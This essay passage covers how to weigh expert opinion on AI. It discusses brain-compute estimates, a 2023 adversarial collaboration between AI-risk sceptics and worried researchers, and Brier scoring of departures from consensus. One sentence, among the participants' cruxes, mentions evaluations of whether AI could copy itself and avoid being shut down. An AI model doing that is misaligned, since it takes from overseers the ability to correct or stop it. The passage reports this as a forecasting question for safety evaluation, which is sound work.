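| How much detail a computer must copy | Neuroscientists and computer scientists, who disagree | Partly, keeping a wide range |
| The least energy that erasing a bit can use | Physicists | Almost completely on the principle, less on how it applies to brains |
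| Whether anyone can create the right software | AI researchers | Very little, because a brain estimate does not answer it |

Carlsmith divided his interviews in much the same way. Open Philanthropy's *Professor David Wolpert, Resident Faculty at the Santa Fe Institute* records a conversation about whether Landauer's principle applies to the brain. Stephen Larson, who helped found a project to simulate a worm, discussed how much computing it takes to model the physical processes in nervous systems.

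Researchers get good feedback when they count synapses and record their signals, but poor feedback on which details matter, because nobody has copied a whole human brain and found out which ones it could do without. Carlsmith's interviewees were also not fully independent, since he found some through other interviewees or his professional contacts. He warned that this probably favoured people who expected lower numbers. An outsider should therefore treat 10¹⁵ as a little low, or at least widen the range above it.

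The exact wording of the question also matters. Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be *enough* to do the brain's tasks, given software that might be very hard to create. A neuroscientist who says that the brain is far too complicated to simulate may be answering a different question, since a computer might do those tasks without copying the brain's methods. Six neuroscientists read a later draft of Carlsmith's report. An outsider who repeated the exercise should ask such readers for an estimate both before and after they read the draft.

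When estimates differ by factors of thousands, averaging their exponents reflects the chosen weights better than averaging the numbers themselves. Suppose an outsider's own reading suggests 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the specialists' middle estimate is 10¹⁵, and the outsider deserves 20% of the weight. Averaging the numbers gives about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the specialists' estimate barely affects the result. Averaging the exponents gives 10^15.6, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, which is 50 times lower.

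The last step is to record what would show the estimate to be wrong. If a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s matched people at every cognitive task, that would prove that this much computing power is enough. Failure would be weak evidence that the estimate was too low, because the software might be at fault.

At 2020 prices, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s took about ten specialised processors costing $100,000 in total, while 10²¹ would have taken 2,500 copies of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion. Even an accurate estimate would not show when AI will match people, because training a system takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures to try to forecast when such training would become affordable. Yudkowsky objected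 in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the comparison is of little use for predicting dates. His objection applies only to this use of the estimate, which is another reason to keep the parts of the question separate.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The most thorough attempt to get both sides of the AI debate to exchange arguments took place in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024) as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

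The team recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had said in the 2022 tournament that AI had less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had suggested many of them.

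For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on all this and the median worried participant 31. Both groups forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

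| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Average at the start | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were starting to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so even this small change was not mainly due to the sceptics' arguments.

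Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well, with at least one exception. The sceptics' summary left out the worried participants' argument that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right, as a reader pointed out in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

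The groups also mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and worried participants an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would then replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were similar, at 40% for worried participants and 30% for sceptics.

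Participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The change is small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

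The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things before giving much weight to long theoretical arguments. Worried participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, noting that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. Each group also expected to learn a lot if its own peers changed their minds. That makes sense if peers respond to new evidence, but it also suggests that 11 people in a group provide fewer than 11 independent opinions.

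A commenter on the institute's summary thought the result was strong evidence against the worried side. In the commenter's view, a complicated argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough, and the sceptics had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. This is a fair use of Lewis's test, but the organisers had chosen sceptics who were unusually unlikely to change their minds, since they still gave low estimates after months of discussing these risks in the tournament. The superforecasters in that tournament had also underestimated AI's progress.

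Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had taken part in similar projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory held.

A reader who trusts both groups equally still has to choose how to combine their answers. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, as with the exponents for the brain, gives about 1.7%. Neither method is clearly right, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the forecasts, to avoid favoring the method that gives the more welcome answer.

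### Keeping score of departures from consensus

Lewis looked at people known for being right against the consensus, and thought they resembled venture capitalists. They beat chance and had some big wins, but most of their contrarian claims still failed. He also relayed the philosopher William MacAskill's warning that some people with good records are just lucky. Anyone who wants to know whether their own departures from the consensus are worth making needs a written record of those departures and how they turned out.

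The Brier score is a simple way to keep one. For each forecast, it is:

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Only questions on which the forecaster disagreed with the specialists should count, because anyone can get a good score by copying them. Here is an invented record of five departures:

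| Specialists' forecast | Own forecast | Did it happen? | Specialists' score | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 60% | No | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 50% | No | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 70% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 40% | No | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | | | **0.27** | **0.24** |

The forecaster did worse than the specialists on three questions out of five but had a slightly better average. Moving halfway towards the specialists each time would have been better still, with an average of 0.22. The record can also show how much weight the forecaster's own view should have had. Let *c* be the specialists' forecast, *d* the forecaster's own forecast minus *c*, and *o* the outcome. The weight that gives the lowest score is:

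best weight = sum of *d*(*o* − *c*) ÷ sum of *d*²

Here it is about 60%, but it would have been 2% if the event in the fourth row had not happened. Five questions are therefore far too few to set a weight.

As a rough example, suppose the specialists always say 20%, the forecaster always says 40%, and the forecaster is right about the probability. The forecaster will score 0.04 better on average, but luck will typically shift the difference on a single question by about 0.2. After nearly 100 questions, the expected advantage is twice the typical effect of luck on the average score. Someone who departed from consensus once a month would need about eight years to face that many. Groups can learn faster by pooling their members' records, provided the questions do not all depend on the same event.

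No such record can cover the risk of extinction, and some researchers object to putting a single probability on it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not chance. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. A researcher can record both figures for a question like extinction, and use single probabilities for questions that will have a clear answer.

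### Where the procedure can go wrong

People who want a particular answer can influence every step. They can split the question to exclude an inconvenient field, choose sympathetic specialists, or dismiss the others as predictable. Lewis admitted in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that such choices offer plenty of "fudge factors" for explaining past cases and for reaching the conclusion one already favours. Three steps with two defensible choices each give eight versions of the procedure. If each version had a 20% chance of giving the desired answer, and their results were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did.

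Writing down the choices before consulting any experts would remove some of this freedom. A researcher could also let an opponent choose half the specialists, as in an adversarial collaboration, and run the same procedure on a question where the researcher likes the expert consensus. If the procedure leads to deference only when the experts agree with the researcher, something has gone wrong. These steps would let other people check the researcher's choices, though they wouldn't stop someone determined to cheat.

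The procedure is also slow. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration spent about 1,200 hours on it in total, judging by the median hours and excluding the organisers' time. AI may eventually help, and in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe using it in a dispute between scientists. For most questions, a short version is enough, in which the researcher looks up an existing survey, asks one specialist the exact question and records the answer. If a decision cannot wait, the researcher can take precautions before settling what to believe.

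A more serious difficulty is that many specialists may not want to discuss an AI that doesn't exist. A chemist asked "Could a superintelligence build this machine?" may reasonably say that the question is not about chemistry. But the same chemist could say which measurements would still be necessary even with a perfect design. Economists did forecast growth under rapid AI progress when the Forecasting Research Institute described the scenario in detail. However, few of the experts it invited joined the sample, and those who did may find the scenario more plausible than their colleagues do. Researchers should therefore report how many specialists declined to answer and not count a refusal as support for either side.
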